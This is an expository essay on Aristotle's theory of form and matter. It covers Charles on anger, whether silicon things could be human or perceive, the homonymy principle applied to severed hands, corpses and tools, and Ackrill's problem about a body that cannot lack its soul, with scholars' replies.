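A more serious regress remains. If the form of Socrates is itself a compound of form and matter, it has a form of its own. If *all* forms involve matter, that second form is also a compound with its own form, and so on. A complete explanation of what Socrates is would then have to list infinitely many forms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers two replies.

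The simpler reply is to stop after one step. The form of the compound involves matter, but that form has a formal part that doesn't. The encyclopedia's example is a computer, whose form might be computing functions in suitable matter, while the formal part of that form is computing functions, which is pure.

The more ambitious reply is that a matter-involving form isn't a compound. Philosophers use form and matter to explain ordinary things like horses, and they don't then need to explain forms in the same way. But the definition of such a form still seems to have some parts that mention matter and some that don't. If the definitions of the parts that don't mention matter do mention it, the regress starts again, and if they don't, the matter-involving form contains a pure form.

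So the regress gives defenders of matter-involving forms a reason to admit that something in those forms is purely formal, though it doesn't refute their view. David Charles, one of its main defenders, denies that we can isolate any purely formal part of psychological activities.

### Anger and the boiling of the blood

Charles's best-known example is anger. In *De Anima* I.1, Aristotle says that a natural scientist would define anger as the boiling of the blood around the heart, and a philosopher would define it as a desire for retaliation. Cohen takes the boiling to be the matter of anger and the desire to be its form. He says that if form and matter are only contingently related, being angry has no essential connection to having boiling blood.

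Charles thinks the desire for retaliation in anger is itself a hot, bodily kind of desire. On his view, we can't divide it into a purely psychological desire and a physical process that happens to accompany it, just as we can't divide snubness into a nose and a shape that is already snub. He calls such activities *inextricably* psycho-physical, meaning that we can't define their psychological side without mentioning the body. He also thinks we can't define the bodily process in purely physical terms, because it's the sort of boiling that belongs to wanting revenge. He applies this account to fear, desire and perception too.

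An obvious objection is that "desire for retaliation" makes sense without any mention of blood. A defender of Charles can answer that the phrase covers too much. Someone might calmly plan for years to get even with a rival, and we could reasonably say that he wants revenge but isn't angry, because he lacks the heat.

Aristotle also says in the same chapter that people get angry over trifles when their bodies are already worked up, and sometimes feel terror when nothing frightening is happening. These cases show that the state of the body strongly affects whether someone has an emotion, but that state could be a cause of the emotion without being part of what the emotion is. Victor Caston, among others, has defended pure forms against Charles's interpretation of the chapter.

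Even if Charles is right, an inextricably bodily activity doesn't have to be an activity of flesh and blood. In *On the Parts of Animals* II.4, Aristotle says fear chills the body, and that bloodless animals are generally more timid than those with blood. So he thinks bloodless animals can be afraid. If the definition of fear must mention something bodily, the chilling is a much better candidate than the blood.

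### Silicon humans and silicon perceivers

If the human form is pure, as it is on Ross's version of the text, its definition doesn't exclude a human being made of silicon. But it doesn't follow that there could be one. Mié thinks forms are pure but not multiply realizable. Even on Cohen's reading, which is the most favorable to silicon, Aristotle's remarks about movement would require material parts that can do what hands, eyes and the rest of the body do.

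If flesh belongs to the human form, a silicon human is impossible in the same way as a snub leg. Better engineering wouldn't help, because the result still wouldn't count as human.

But a leg can still be concave. Likewise, something that can't be human because it has no flesh might still perceive, if perceiving is more like concavity than snubness. Z.11 doesn't settle this, but a definition of a perceiver that required flesh would exclude insects and squid, which Aristotle thinks can feel without it. So flesh could be part of the definition of a human being without being part of the definition of a perceiver.

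Someone might object that there is no such thing as perceiving in general. Aristotle says in *De Anima* II.3 that there is no soul apart from the particular kinds of soul, just as there is no figure apart from triangles, squares and so on. Perhaps, then, there is only human perceiving, squid perceiving and the like, each requiring its own kind of matter, as snubness requires a nose. If so, a machine couldn't perceive in the way a human being or a squid does, but this wouldn't rule out kinds of perceiver that Aristotle didn't know about.

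Charles's view raises a different difficulty for a silicon mind. If perceiving is inextricably bodily, a machine would need more than the right pattern of inputs and outputs to perceive, because the right sort of process would also have to occur in its body. The same goes for emotions. A machine in which nothing like heating ever took place couldn't be angry in Aristotle's sense, even if it reliably took revenge on people who insulted it.

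## The severed hand that is a hand only by name

Aristotle says in Z.11 that a hand is part of a human being only when it can do its work. Elsewhere he makes the stronger claim that a hand unable to do its work is a hand only in name. He applies this homonymy principle to both corpses and statues. A fresh corpse has roughly the right material and a statue has the wrong material, so comparing the two is a good way to find out how much the material matters.

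### Same name, different definition

Aristotle calls two things homonyms when they share a name but the name has a different definition for each. In *Aristotle, Metaphysics and the Delicacy of Anachronism*, the Aristotle scholar Christopher Shields gives Marshall the example of "club," which can mean a place where people dance or a stick for hitting people, and the two meanings are unrelated.

Shields contrasts this with Aristotle's own example, "healthy." Socrates is healthy, and so are his complexion and his diet, but not in the same sense. His complexion is healthy because it indicates that he is. We have to mention a person's health to explain what a healthy complexion is, but we can explain a person's health without mentioning complexions. Shields calls this *core-dependent* homonymy.

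"Dead hand" seems to work more like "healthy complexion" than like "club." A dead hand is what remains of a living one, so we can't explain what it is without mentioning living hands. The same goes for a painted hand, which is a picture of one. But a dead hand is closer to a real hand than a painted one is. It used to be a hand, and an anatomist could still work out from its bones and joints how hands grip, while a painting has only the outline and the colour.

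Aristotle doesn't dwell on this difference. He lists dead, painted and sculpted parts together because none of them can do what the living part does, and for his purposes it doesn't matter how close they come to doing it.

### The principle and its reason

In *De Anima II.1*, Aristotle compares an eye that has lost its sight to an eye of stone or paint. He then says that what holds for the part must hold for the whole living body. A body is therefore potentially alive only while it still has its soul.

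In *On the Parts of Animals* I.1, Aristotle uses the principle against Democritus, who thought that everyone knows what a human being is because we recognise one by shape and colour. Aristotle replies that a corpse has the same shape as a living person but isn't a human being. Likewise, he says, a hand of bronze or wood is a hand in name only, like a physician in a painting, who can't treat anybody, or a flute in a sculpture, which can't be played.

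Aristotle uses the principle differently in *On the Generation of Animals* II.1, where he explains how an embryo gets its parts. He argues that each part comes into being already alive, because there is no such thing as a face, or even flesh, without soul in it. Once the life has gone, we use these words as we would for a face made of stone or wood.

Aristotle gives the general reason in *Meteorology* IV.12: "a thing really is itself when it can perform its function." An eye, for instance, is really an eye when it can see, and otherwise it is an eye only in name. The homonymy principle, then, is that if a kind of thing has a defining function, anything that can't perform that function doesn't belong to the kind, whatever people call it.

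The important word is "can." An eye in the dark is still an eye, because it still has the power to see.

None of these four passages mentions a severed hand. In the *Meteorology* the hand belongs to a dead man. Cutting comes up in *Metaphysics* VII.10, where Aristotle says an animal's parts can't exist apart from the animal, and that a dead finger is a finger only in name. He doesn't seem to think it matters here whether a part has died or been cut off, but the difference turns out to matter a good deal.

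### Stone eyes and wooden saws

A stone eye can't see and a wooden saw can't cut, and both are made of the wrong material. Because the wrong material and the inability to function occur together in these examples, either could be Aristotle's reason for saying that these things are an eye and a saw in name only.

Aristotle's wording gives the stuff reading some support. When he rejects hands of bronze or wood, he also rejects any hand "constituted in any but the appropriate way." And to show how far a dead face is from being a face, he compares it to a face-shaped object made of the wrong material.

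A dead eye has only one of the two faults. It has an eye's material, at least for a few hours, but it can't see. Aristotle still doesn't call it an eye, and he mentions it together with the stone eye, so having the right material isn't enough. He then says that a wooden saw is no more a saw than one in a picture. The picture's material is hardly the problem, because a saw painted on a sheet of iron wouldn't cut either. All four objects share the same fault, which is that they can't do the job.

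The opposite case would be something that works despite its unusual material. Aristotle doesn't give one, but his remark about stone flutes comes close. He says that people might still call them flutes, and he presumably means sculpted flutes that nobody can play. But some jade flutes can be played, so his reason for excluding the sculpted ones doesn't apply to them, and it would be strange to call them flutes in name only.

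The material matters because it explains the failure. A stone eye can't see because stone doesn't let light through, and since it can't see, it isn't an eye. Here Aristotle starts with something that can't do its job and often finds the reason in its material, whereas with axes and saws he started with the job and worked out which materials could do it.

We can read the phrase about the "appropriate way" similarly. It doesn't specify what makes a way of constituting a hand appropriate, but Aristotle's next examples are the painted physician and the sculpted flute, which fall short because they can't do what their names imply.

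### Flesh, copper and fire

Aristotle extends the principle beyond organs and tools, which have obvious jobs. In the *Meteorology* he says that flesh has a function too, though a less obvious one than the tongue's, and that the function of fire is perhaps even harder to specify. Even copper and silver are what they are because of some power to act on other things or be acted on by them.

He also explains why this is hard to see. Things range from mostly matter to mostly form, and the more matter predominates, the less obvious it is what a thing is for. Ackrill quotes a similar remark from *On Generation and Corruption*, where Aristotle says that people are more inclined to think that a corpse still has flesh and bone than that it still has a hand or an arm.

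This makes it hard to tell when a stuff has stopped being what it was. Aristotle mentions ancient corpses that suddenly turn to ashes in the grave, and very old fruit that keeps its shape after losing its taste.

However, it isn't clear how special the powers of flesh are. In the *Meteorology* Aristotle says that heat and cold, with the motions they set up, are enough to produce flesh, bone and sinew, and that these materials differ in qualities such as hardness and tension. Heat and cold can't produce a hand, just as they can produce copper but not a saw. But in *On the Generation of Animals* he says that heat and cold can make the parts of an embryo hard, soft, sticky or brittle without making them flesh or bone. Flesh and bone also require a movement that comes from the male parent. He compares this to making a sword, where heat softens the iron but the movements of the smith's tools produce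 the blade.

Perhaps Aristotle thinks of heat and cold as tools in both works, and mentions what guides them only in the second. But the passages suggest different views of flesh. Ordinary physical processes could in principle make flesh anywhere if it is whatever has a certain hardness, tension and so on, but not if it must also get its form from a living parent.

Burnyeat takes the homonymy principle to mark an unbridgeable gap between living and nonliving matter. But Aristotle also applies it to copper and fire, and Cohen objects that if Aristotle had intended such a gap, we would expect him to apply the principle only to living things. Cohen also points out that a working eye and a blind one can differ physically, as well as in whether they can see. So someone who accepts the principle can still explain the loss of sight by a change in the eye's material.

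The stuff reading also becomes harder to state using the word "flesh." If flesh is flesh because of what it can do, someone who insists that a hand must be made of flesh is already requiring certain powers, not just certain ingredients.

### "But as things are, it is an axe"

One short sentence in *De Anima* may limit the principle. Aristotle asks us to imagine that an axe is a natural body, in which case being an axe would be its soul. If it lost this, he says, it would no longer be an axe, except homonymously. He then adds four Greek words, *nun d' esti pelekus*, roughly "but as things are, it is an axe."

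Cohen describes two ways to read this. Aristotle may be dropping the supposition. An axe isn't a living thing and has no soul to lose, so it's just an axe. Or he may be taking back what he said would follow, and mean that an axe remains an axe even when it can't chop, because it isn't a living thing. On this second reading, he is refusing to apply the homonymy principle to axes.

Translations differ here. J. A. Smith's, on the website Classics in the History of Psychology, has "it is just an axe," followed by the explanation that it lacks what would make its essence a soul. An English version shown beside the Greek on the Logic Museum website has "it is really an axe," which fits better with the idea that an axe stays an axe whatever happens to it.

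Cohen thinks Aristotle is dropping the supposition, and he bases this on the next sentence. That sentence begins with "for," so it should give a reason, and it says that a soul is the essence only of a natural body with its own source of motion and rest. This explains why an axe has no soul, but not why a ruined axe should still be an axe.

Cohen's argument is good. The wooden saw in the *Meteorology* also supports it, since Aristotle applies the principle there to a tool. But a wooden saw could never cut, so the example doesn't show what he would say about a tool that used to work.

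### Unsuitable, damaged or detached

The things Aristotle calls homonymous lack their functions for different reasons. A stone eye can't see because stone is the wrong material. A blind person's eye is made of suitable material, but disease or injury has damaged it. A freshly severed hand may have little wrong with it except its separation from the body. Aristotle treats unsuitable material, damage and separation alike, but Ackrill raises several cases where it's not obvious that he should.

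Ackrill begins with a blunt axe that somebody could easily sharpen. He finds it more natural to say that an axe stops being an axe only when it loses its power to cut for good. Similarly, a man who has mislaid his pen may not have lost it.

But permanence is an awkward test. In the *Categories* Aristotle says that someone who has gone blind doesn't recover his sight, and that bald men don't regain their hair. Ackrill can't tell whether this is a point about concepts or a factual claim. If it's a factual claim, it no longer holds for all blindness, because surgeons now restore sight by replacing a clouded lens. So if an eye stops being a real eye only when it loses its sight permanently, an eye blinded by a cataract was an eye in name only before anyone knew how to operate, and an eye in the same condition today is a real one. But whether something is an eye surely doesn't depend on what surgeons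 can do.

The blunt axe may still have some of its power, since it will split soft wood if someone swings it hard enough. Damage usually comes in degrees, and there may be no exact point at which a neglected axe becomes an axe in name only.

Ackrill's next case is a carburettor, the part that supplies fuel in older petrol engines. A mechanic has taken it out of the car, and it is lying on the bench in perfect condition. It can't supply fuel there, but it would be odd to say that it isn't a carburettor. Ackrill raises the same problem with a new rudder not yet fitted to a boat. Aristotle argues in *Metaphysics* IX.3 that a thing can have a power without using it, but he doesn't make clear which of the conditions for *using* a power are also conditions for *having* it.

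One way to decide is to ask what would have to change for the thing to work. The carburettor needs only a change in its surroundings. The blunt axe needs a small change in itself, and a stone eye would need its stone replaced. By this test, a detached part that is otherwise sound still has its power but lacks the opportunity to use it.

A severed hand is more complicated than a carburettor, because separating it from the body also damages it. The cut injures nerves and blood vessels, which a surgeon has to repair when sewing the hand back on, and without blood the rest of the hand soon dies. Aristotle could have given this explanation, because he says in *De Anima* II.4 that nothing can exist once it has lost its nutrition.

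He also knew of living things that survive cutting. In II.2 he says that when someone cuts certain insects in two, each piece still perceives and moves, and so must have imagination and desire as well. Plant cuttings also go on living. He might reply that each half of the insect has become a small animal, which a hand can't do. Even so, the insects show that he doesn't think cutting a part off is enough to deprive it of life, because whether it lives depends on whether it keeps its powers.

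Someone could object that a hand, unlike half an insect, is a tool of the whole animal. Shields stresses in his interview with Marshall that for Aristotle an organ is a tool whose unity comes from its role in something larger. On this view, a hand that belongs to nobody has lost the role that made it a hand. But a hammer in a shop is still a hammer, even though it isn't yet anybody's tool.

Ackrill's hardest case is the dead body that doctors could revive. Suppose someone's heart stops and paramedics restart it a few minutes later. We can say that the body kept its power to live throughout, so it was never really dead and the homonymy principle doesn't apply. Or we can say that it died and came back to life, so a body in name only became a real body again. The first description seems better for a stopped heart, but it would be less convincing for a body revived after a century in a freezer,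 if that ever happened.

Ackrill warns against dismissing talk of reviving the dead as a contradiction, because future medicine may change what people mean by "life." But he doesn't think allowing for such cases would solve the deeper problem of how a living body can be matter that might have lacked its soul.

### A liver outside the body

Transplant surgery has made it ordinary to reuse organs. A donated kidney can spend many hours on ice between two bodies. It makes no urine during that time, but it will start again once surgeons connect it to the recipient's blood supply, if they don't wait too long.

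Now suppose that an organ keeps functioning outside the body. Surgeons connect a liver from a dead donor to a machine that supplies it with blood at body temperature. Three days later they transplant it, and it works normally in the patient.

For those three days the liver isn't part of any human being. If a liver's function is to do things like make bile, it can perform that function in the machine. If its function is to serve the body of an animal, it can't do that there, but it's in much the same position as the carburettor on the bench. Either way, it has the power that makes something a liver, as its later work in the patient confirms.

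This is hard to reconcile with Aristotle's statement that an animal's parts can't exist apart from the animal. It is also unclear what he should say about the liver's soul, since he thinks that no part is really a part without one, and the donor is dead. He could treat the liver like a plant cutting, with a minimal life of its own. Or he could say that it is a liver throughout but isn't a *part* of anything until the transplant. The second answer is simpler and keeps his reason for the homonymy principle, but it gives up some of what he says about severed parts.

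### What the principle requires of material

Aristotle's reason in the *Meteorology* is that a thing really is what we call it if it can perform its function, and is that thing only in name if it can't.

The first half is the homonymy principle, which excludes things because of what they can't do. To exclude something because of its material, we need the further premise that the material can't perform the function. It's obvious that stone can't see, but for an unfamiliar material somebody would have to find out whether it could. The principle therefore gives no reason to prefer flesh to other materials, and it doesn't imply that every material will do.

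To belong to a kind, a thing must have the kind's function as well as the ability to perform it, although the second half sounds as if the ability were enough. A coin can turn a screw, but it isn't a screwdriver, because turning screws isn't what it's for. Nearly all of Aristotle's examples are cases of failure, so they don't show how something made of an unusual material could come to have the function of a hand or an eye.

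Aristotle doesn't consider a bronze hand that could grip and feel, which is roughly what makers of advanced prostheses are trying to build. His stated objection to a bronze hand is that it can't do a hand's work, and this doesn't apply to one that can. He might still have rejected a working bronze hand on other grounds, such as a definition of human beings that includes flesh.

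## The puzzle of a body that cannot lack its soul

The bronze in a sphere exists before the sphere is made and remains after it is melted down. But an animal's body doesn't outlast the animal, since Aristotle says that a corpse is a body in name only. The body doesn't exist before the animal either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Aristotle's psychology points out that bodies don't exist first and then receive souls, as lumps of bronze exist before a sculptor shapes them.

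Ackrill turned this contrast into an objection to Aristotle's definition of the soul. Scholars now call it Ackrill's problem, and it goes like this:

1. The matter of a thing could have existed without the form it now has.
2. The matter of an animal is its organic body, and the form of that body is the animal's soul.
3. Nothing is an organic body unless it is alive, which means that it has a soul.
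4. So an animal's body could not have existed without a soul.

The conclusion contradicts the first two premises, which together imply that the body could have existed without its soul.

### What the argument needs

The first premise is the contingency requirement. Aristotle introduced matter to explain change, and Ackrill thinks we can distinguish matter from form only if we can identify the matter without relying on the form. Peramatzis adds that matter should have a nature of its own. If its nature depended entirely on the form, it would be hard to say what matter contributes to the account.

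The requirement is only that the matter could have lacked the form, even if it never did. Suppose someone pours molten copper and tin into a round mould, so that the bronze first forms there, and nobody ever melts the sphere. This bronze is always a sphere, but it meets the requirement because it could have been a cube if the mould had been cubic.

The third premise is the homonymy principle, applied to whole bodies. It doesn't imply the conclusion on its own. Nobody is a bachelor unless he is unmarried, but any bachelor could have been married, because the same man would still have existed. To reach the conclusion, we have to add that a body, unlike a bachelor, could not have been the same thing without being alive. Ackrill adds this premise when he says that the body "depends for its very identity on its being alive."

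Ackrill objects that whatever has a form must be such that it might have lacked it, and that Aristotle can't allow this for living bodies. This differs from the cruder objection that Aristotle needs the body both to have a soul, because it's alive, and to lack one, because it's only matter. That would be absurd, but Aristotle's theory doesn't imply it. The bronze in a sphere is round, and it doesn't also have to be not round.

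Ackrill also puts the point in terms of time, saying that until there is a living thing, no body is potentially alive, and once there is one, its body is necessarily alive. Cohen objects that this makes the homonymy principle sound like a ban on making animals as Frankenstein did, by putting life into a finished but lifeless body. He agrees that Aristotle would have found that incomprehensible, but he thinks the real question is whether we can pick out something in a living animal that now works in the ways that make it alive, and that will still exist for a while after it stops working. This seems a better way to put the question, because the matter's history is irrelevant, as it was for the bronze that was never a lump. But Cohen's objection corrects Ackrill's wording more than his argument.

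Ackrill looks for something that could play this part at three levels of an animal's matter.

### Organs

The obvious candidate is the body as a set of organs, such as a head, arms, eyes and a heart, because Aristotle's definition of the soul mentions organs. The homonymy principle also rules out this candidate most directly. Ackrill says that a person's head didn't exist before birth and won't, strictly speaking, exist after death. He must mean "before birth" loosely, since a newborn's head is already some months old, but the point holds for the time before there was a living embryo.

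One response is to count a corpse as the same body that was once alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this doesn't explain what the animal came from, because before the animal existed there was no body at all, living or dead. A body that survived death would be enough to satisfy the contingency requirement. But Aristotle also wants matter to explain how new things come into existence, which requires something to be there beforehand.

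### Flesh and bone

A severed hand may no longer be a hand, but it still seems to be the same flesh and bone. Wiggins was content with this answer and compared flesh and bones to the iron of an axe.

Aristotle gives this candidate some support. When he discusses the matter of human beings, he usually mentions flesh and bone, not limbs and organs. Ackrill notices that in *Metaphysics* VII.10–11, Aristotle mentions organs when he is arguing that we can't define a form without its material parts, and flesh and bone when he is arguing the opposite. We would expect this if he found it easier to think of flesh apart from the human form than to think of a hand apart from it.

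However, Aristotle also says that flesh has a function and that there is no flesh without soul in it. This spoils the comparison with iron. An axe needs iron, or something equally hard, but iron is also found in nails and in the ground. If flesh is by definition part of a living thing, it can't exist outside one.

Wiggins worried about how the same flesh and bones could make up both a body and a person. Ackrill thinks this is no problem for Aristotle, for whom a person simply is a living body of a certain sort. Ackrill finds it harder to see what we learn from being told that flesh and bones make up a living body. We learn something when we hear that a wall consists of bricks, because bricks can exist without being in a wall, but we would learn much less if bricks were by definition parts of walls.

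The case against flesh is more open to dispute than the case against organs. It depends on the passages where Aristotle gives flesh a function. If flesh were only the material that heat and cold can produce, as he describes in the *Meteorology*, a fresh corpse would still contain it, and flesh would meet the contingency requirement.

### Earth and water

The four elements meet the requirement easily. The water in an animal's body could just as well have been in a river. In one passage of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle calls the elements the matter of a human being. But Ackrill thinks they are too remote from the animal to be the matter in Aristotle's definition of the soul.

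His main evidence is *Metaphysics* IX.7 (also cited as Theta.7), where Aristotle asks when one thing is potentially another. Aristotle first argues that neither medicine nor luck can heal just anything, so only a certain kind of thing is potentially healthy. He then gives different tests for things that people make and things that grow.

Some material is potentially a house if nothing in it prevents it from becoming one and nobody has to add, remove or change anything first. Bricks and timber presumably meet this condition, but a clay pit doesn't. A growing thing is potentially whatever it will become by itself if nothing outside it interferes. Earth isn't potentially a human being, because it won't become one by itself. Neither is a seed at first, since it has to enter something else and change there. It is potentially a human being only once it has acquired the right attributes through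 its own source of movement. Aristotle compares the seed before this stage to earth, which isn't potentially a statue until it has become bronze.

He finds the same distinction in ordinary language. We call a casket wooden, and we might call wood "earthen," but we don't call the casket earthen. The wood is what is potentially a casket, so the wood is its matter. By the same reasoning, an animal's matter would be its flesh and bone or its organs, not the earth and water in them.

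So the elements and flesh fail for opposite reasons. The elements can exist without a soul but aren't potentially alive, while flesh is close enough to the animal to be its matter but can't exist without a soul.

The growing embryo seems more promising, since it is what passes the test in IX.7, but it is already alive. In *On the Generation of Animals* II.3, Aristotle says that the seeds and foetuses of animals are no less alive than plants. They first have the power of nutrition, then perception, and finally whatever is peculiar to their kind. Ackrill considers whether this would make it contingent that a human body has a human soul, since the body might have stopped developing at the animal stage. It would, but such a body would still have had a lower kind of soul, so it could have lacked reason but not life.

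Ackrill also asks whether the trouble comes from Aristotle's attempt to define soul in general, and whether earth and water could at least be the matter of plants, the simplest living things. He thinks not, because a plant's matter would have to be something like plant fibre, which is also alive.

### "Potentially alive"

Aristotle defines the soul as the form of a body that is *potentially* alive, but he says that only a body that still has its soul is "potentially capable of living" (*De Anima* II.1, trans. J. A. Smith). This is puzzling because "potentially alive" sounds like a description of a body that might or might not be living.

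His next remark, about seeds and fruits, is harder to interpret. Smith has him say that they "possess the qualification," which would make a seed potentially alive already. Ackrill takes him to mean that a seed is only potentially such a body, meaning that it may grow into something that is potentially alive. Ackrill's version fits better with IX.7, where the seed isn't yet potentially a human being. But Smith's version wouldn't solve the problem either, because Aristotle thinks that seeds have a kind of life, so they would only be another example of matter that already has a soul.

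This leads to a version of the problem that concerns potentiality and actuality. Each of the two uses of this pair that Ackrill distinguishes, for materials and for powers, depends on something that might not have been the case:

- **Materials.** In *Metaphysics* IX.8, which the Logic Museum website prints in Greek and English, Aristotle says that matter is potential because it may come to its form. We can go on calling bronze potential once it is a statue, but only because it didn't have to become one.
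- **Powers.** Someone who is using her sight might not have used it, and would still have had it.

The contrast between potentiality and actuality, as applied to materials, doesn't fit a living body, because there was no body that might have remained lifeless. Applying it to powers seems more promising, since a dog that is looking at something might have been asleep. But that example contrasts having a power with using it, and the soul, as a first actuality, consists in *having* the powers of life.

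To be a body with working organs is to have the powers to feed, perceive, move and so on. If being alive means having those same powers, whether or not the animal is using them, then any body that meets Aristotle's description of the potentially living is actually alive, and "potentially" no longer distinguishes it from a living body.

### The cake and the cupboard

Ackrill thinks matter and form are clear and helpful in many other cases, so he doesn't conclude that Aristotle should have used them only to explain change. He offers two suggestions about why they cause trouble here.

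One comparison is between a cupboard and a cake. After a carpenter has built a cupboard, we can still see the timber, hinges and screws, and those same hinges might have gone into something else. After a cook has baked a cake, we can't find the eggs and sugar. We can talk about the eggs that went in, and for some mixtures we might even recover the ingredients by another process, but the eggs are now in the cake only potentially, if at all.

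Aristotle's standard examples of matter and form are like a cupboard, whose wood is still there after it is built, while flesh and bone are like a cake. He says in his biological works that flesh and bone form through processes similar to cooking, and they have powers that their ingredients didn't have. Flesh came from earth and water, but earth and water can't be what is now flesh, because they are no longer there.

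This explains well why the elements make poor matter for an animal, but it doesn't fully explain what is wrong with flesh. Bronze is something like a cake, since a smith makes it by melting copper and tin together, and nobody can then pick out the tin. Yet bronze is Aristotle's favourite example of matter, and it can be a sphere, a statue or a lump. So a new stuff with new powers can meet the contingency requirement. Flesh fails only because Aristotle also makes being alive part of what flesh is.

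### Powers and structures

Ackrill's other suggestion is about forms that are powers. When the form is an arrangement, as in a sandwich, the matter is easy to identify, because the cook could have put the same bread and cheese together differently or left them apart.

However, an axe's power to chop depends on its shape as well as its wood and iron. If the matter is just the wood and iron, it doesn't include the thin edge or the way the head fits the handle. If we count these as part of the matter, even though shape was the original example of a form, then the matter can't lack the power, since an exact copy of a working axe would also chop.

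We can change a thing's structure and keep its ingredients, but we can't take away its power and leave its whole constitution as it was. So its power isn't related to its constitution as its structure is to its ingredients. Ackrill says something similar about potentiality and actuality. It's easy to distinguish having a power from using it, but hard to think of *having* a power as the use of some further power.

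This applies to axes as much as to animals, so by itself it doesn't show that living bodies are peculiar. It is also weaker than the homonymy principle. Iron with that edge on that handle is bound to chop, but the same iron could have had a different edge. Likewise, a body with exactly the constitution of a living dog is bound to be alive, which leaves open whether the same body could have had a different constitution. The homonymy principle adds that, with a different constitution, it would not have been a body at all.

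But the point about powers makes it harder to escape the problem by describing the body in more physical detail. Aristotle needs matter suited to the soul, and the more of the relevant structure we include in our description, the harder it is for matter that fits the description to lack the soul.

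## Answers to the puzzle

Ackrill's problem would disappear if a living body could lose its soul and remain the same body, if the soul's matter were something other than that body, or if matter didn't have to be capable of lacking its form. Each answer has had defenders, and some philosophers combine them.

### Loosening the homonymy principle

Ackrill's cases of the blunt axe and the revivable body suggest one answer, which is to apply the homonymy principle only to things that have lost their function for good. Aristotle never discusses such cases, so he could accept this without taking back anything he says about corpses or stone eyes.

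Ackrill is sure that this doesn't go to the root of the problem, though he doesn't say why. The reason seems to be that whatever keeps the body in existence also preserves its soul. We still call a blunt axe an axe because we think it hasn't really lost the power to chop. That power is the form of an axe, so the blunt axe still has its form. Likewise, if a body with a stopped heart is still a body because it still has the power to live, then it still has a soul, though an inactive one, and so it isn't the body without a soul that we were looking for.

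Tardigrades, animals about half a millimetre long, can dry out almost completely, show no measurable metabolism for years and then revive in water. A dried tardigrade still has the structures it needs for living and lacks only water. We could call it a lifeless body that is potentially alive, which is what Ackrill wanted, but then we would have to deny that it has a soul. That would treat the soul as something an animal does, whereas Aristotle treats it as a set of powers that an animal has even when asleep.

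A bolder answer is to drop the principle for organs and bodies, so that a corpse is the same body that used to be alive. This allows a body to exist without a soul, but it doesn't explain what the animal came from, and it conflicts with Aristotle's view that a thing's function makes it what it is. Some medieval philosophers said that the body survives death anyway, for reasons discussed below.

### Two bodies

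Cohen keeps Aristotle's homonymy principle and adds a second term. The *body* exists only while the animal is alive. The BODY is what most people mean by "body," and it goes on existing for a while after death. It isn't the corpse, because it existed before the animal died, and a corpse begins to exist only at death. Cohen says that the body's essential properties are accidental to the BODY, so when the BODY stops functioning, the body ceases to exist but the BODY doesn't.

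Christopher Shields and Jennifer Whiting make similar proposals, which *The Many Forms of Pluralism* (Dowd 2017) discusses together. Shields distinguishes an animal's *organic* matter, which has to be alive, from its *non-organic* matter, which happens to be alive. Whiting distinguishes flesh defined by its function from flesh defined by its composition. The meat in a butcher's window is flesh by composition, but it no longer does anything that flesh does in an animal.

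Aristotle gives this answer some support in *On Generation and Corruption* I.5, where he says that "flesh" and "bone" can refer to the matter or to the form. He is explaining how an animal's flesh can grow although its matter keeps flowing in and out. The distinction would also make sense of his different accounts of how flesh is produced. Heat and cold could be enough to produce flesh by composition, as he suggests in the *Meteorology*, while flesh by function would also need the movement that comes from the parent.

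Shields uses the replacement of matter to argue that the organic body depends on the soul. A grown man's body contains almost none of the material it contained when he was three, yet it is the same body. Shields thinks it is the same because it has the same soul. Dowd replies that the body's structure could explain this instead, since it changes only gradually. He doesn't think the structure is the soul under another name, because Aristotle denies that the soul is a way of combining the body's parts. The reply seems fair, although a defender of Shields could ask what keeps the structure so stable while the material changes. Aristotle would cite the soul's power of nutrition.

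Dowd objects mainly that the two-body answer limits the contingency requirement to non-organic matter without explaining why organic matter should be exempt. Its defenders can reply that this is because we define organic matter by its function, but then it's unclear why we should call the organic body matter at all. Non-organic matter meets Ackrill's requirement, since it can exist with or without the soul. If meeting that requirement is what makes something matter, Aristotle should have called the soul the form of the non-organic body, but he calls it the form of an organic one.

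### The body-body problem

Cohen borrows the distinction between the body and the BODY from Bernard Williams, who objected that it leaves us with two things where we expected one. As Cohen reports the objection, psychologists study the body and physiologists study the BODY. Hylomorphism was supposed to spare us from asking how a mind is related to a body, but now we have to ask how a body is related to a BODY.

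Cohen agrees that this may be just as hard a question, but he insists, against Burnyeat, that the two needn't consist of different matter. Caluori (2003), in *Aristoteles über Leiber und Leichen*, is more optimistic and argues that the problem can be solved if we distinguish several concepts of matter in Aristotle.

How serious the problem is depends on whether the body and the BODY are two things. "Body" might work like "prime minister." A prime minister who loses an election stops being prime minister but doesn't stop existing, and we don't need a theory of how the prime minister interacts with the person who holds the office. If a body is just a BODY that happens to be working, there is no body-body problem. But then Ackrill was wrong to say that the body depends for its very identity on being alive, and the homonymy principle is only a rule about when to use a word. Cohen doesn't want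 to reduce the principle to that.

Alternatively, the body and the BODY might be two things in the same place, as some philosophers say of a statue and its bronze. Melting the statue destroys it but not the bronze. This relation is strange, but less strange than the one between mind and body in Descartes. He held that the mind has no size, which makes it hard to see how it could move an arm. The body and the BODY, by contrast, both have arms, and they are the same size and weight.

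Williams's objection still has some force. A physiologist can describe what happens in the BODY when light enters the eye, but the two-body answer doesn't explain why a BODY in that state is a body that sees. But Ackrill's problem was only about whether the soul's matter could exist without the soul, so an answer to it doesn't have to explain perception.

### Elements in a mixture

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the best way to resolve the contradiction is to apply the two requirements to different levels of an animal's matter. The organic body is the animal's proximate matter and has to be alive, but the matter at lower levels doesn't. Even if flesh and bone can't exist without life, earth and water obviously can. This differs from the two-body answer because the lifeless matter doesn't have to be a body, or even flesh. A research project described in the Berliner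 Antike-Kolleg's *Exploring Aristotle's Homonymy of the Body* likewise aims to show that there may be an underlying level of matter that has its form only contingently.

Ackrill objected that earth and water are too remote to be potentially alive. A defender of levels can accept this, because on that view the organic body is what is potentially alive. The elements only have to be there before the animal is born and after it dies.

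However, it isn't clear that the elements are there in between. In *On Generation and Corruption* I.10, Aristotle considers an argument that nothing can ever be mixed. If the ingredients survive unchanged, they are no more mixed than before, and if they no longer exist, they can't be mixed. He answers that the ingredients exist in the mixture potentially but not actually. The mixture is a new stuff, although the powers of its ingredients survive in it.

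He distinguishes this from putting small pieces side by side. Barley and wheat may look like a single stuff from a distance, but somebody with good enough eyesight would see separate grains. A real mixture has no grains, because every part is the same as the whole. Flesh is a real mixture, so it contains no actual water. The water an animal drinks stops being water when it becomes flesh, and the water that drains from a corpse is new water.

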